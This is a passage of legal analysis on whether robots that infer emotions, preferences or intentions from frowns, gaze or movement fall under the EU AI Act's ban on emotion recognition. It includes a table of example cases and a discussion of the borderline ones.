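| A household robot infers that its owner is annoyed | Emotion recognition, high-risk |
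| A program records that somebody frowned, and infers nothing | Not emotion recognition |
| A program infers what people want from typed text alone | Not emotion recognition, because the text isn't biometric data |
| A robot infers from frowns that someone prefers single-glass trips, without naming an emotion | Unclear |
| A robot infers from gaze which object someone is about to pick up | Unclear |

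The definition doesn't mention preferences, which differ from emotions, so a designer could argue that a network that turns a frown directly into a reward never infers an emotion. This argument looks weak for faces and voices. The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction and amusement, and the Commission warns against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". A network that detects from a face whether someone has just gained or lost money would be hard to distinguish from one that detects satisfaction.

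The word "intentions" makes the ban hard to apply to gaze. The guidelines allow a university to track where students look during an online exam, because this doesn't identify or infer emotions. But a robot that uses eye tracking to predict which part a worker is about to reach for does seem to infer an intention. The ban might cover this fairly harmless aid to cooperation on the Commission's reading, though it might not on the article's wording. The guidelines aren't binding, so the courts could decide either way.

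A record of which objects somebody moved during a demonstration, and in what order, is probably not biometric data. A detailed analysis of how they moved their arms might be, and using it to infer that they were impatient would probably count as emotion recognition.
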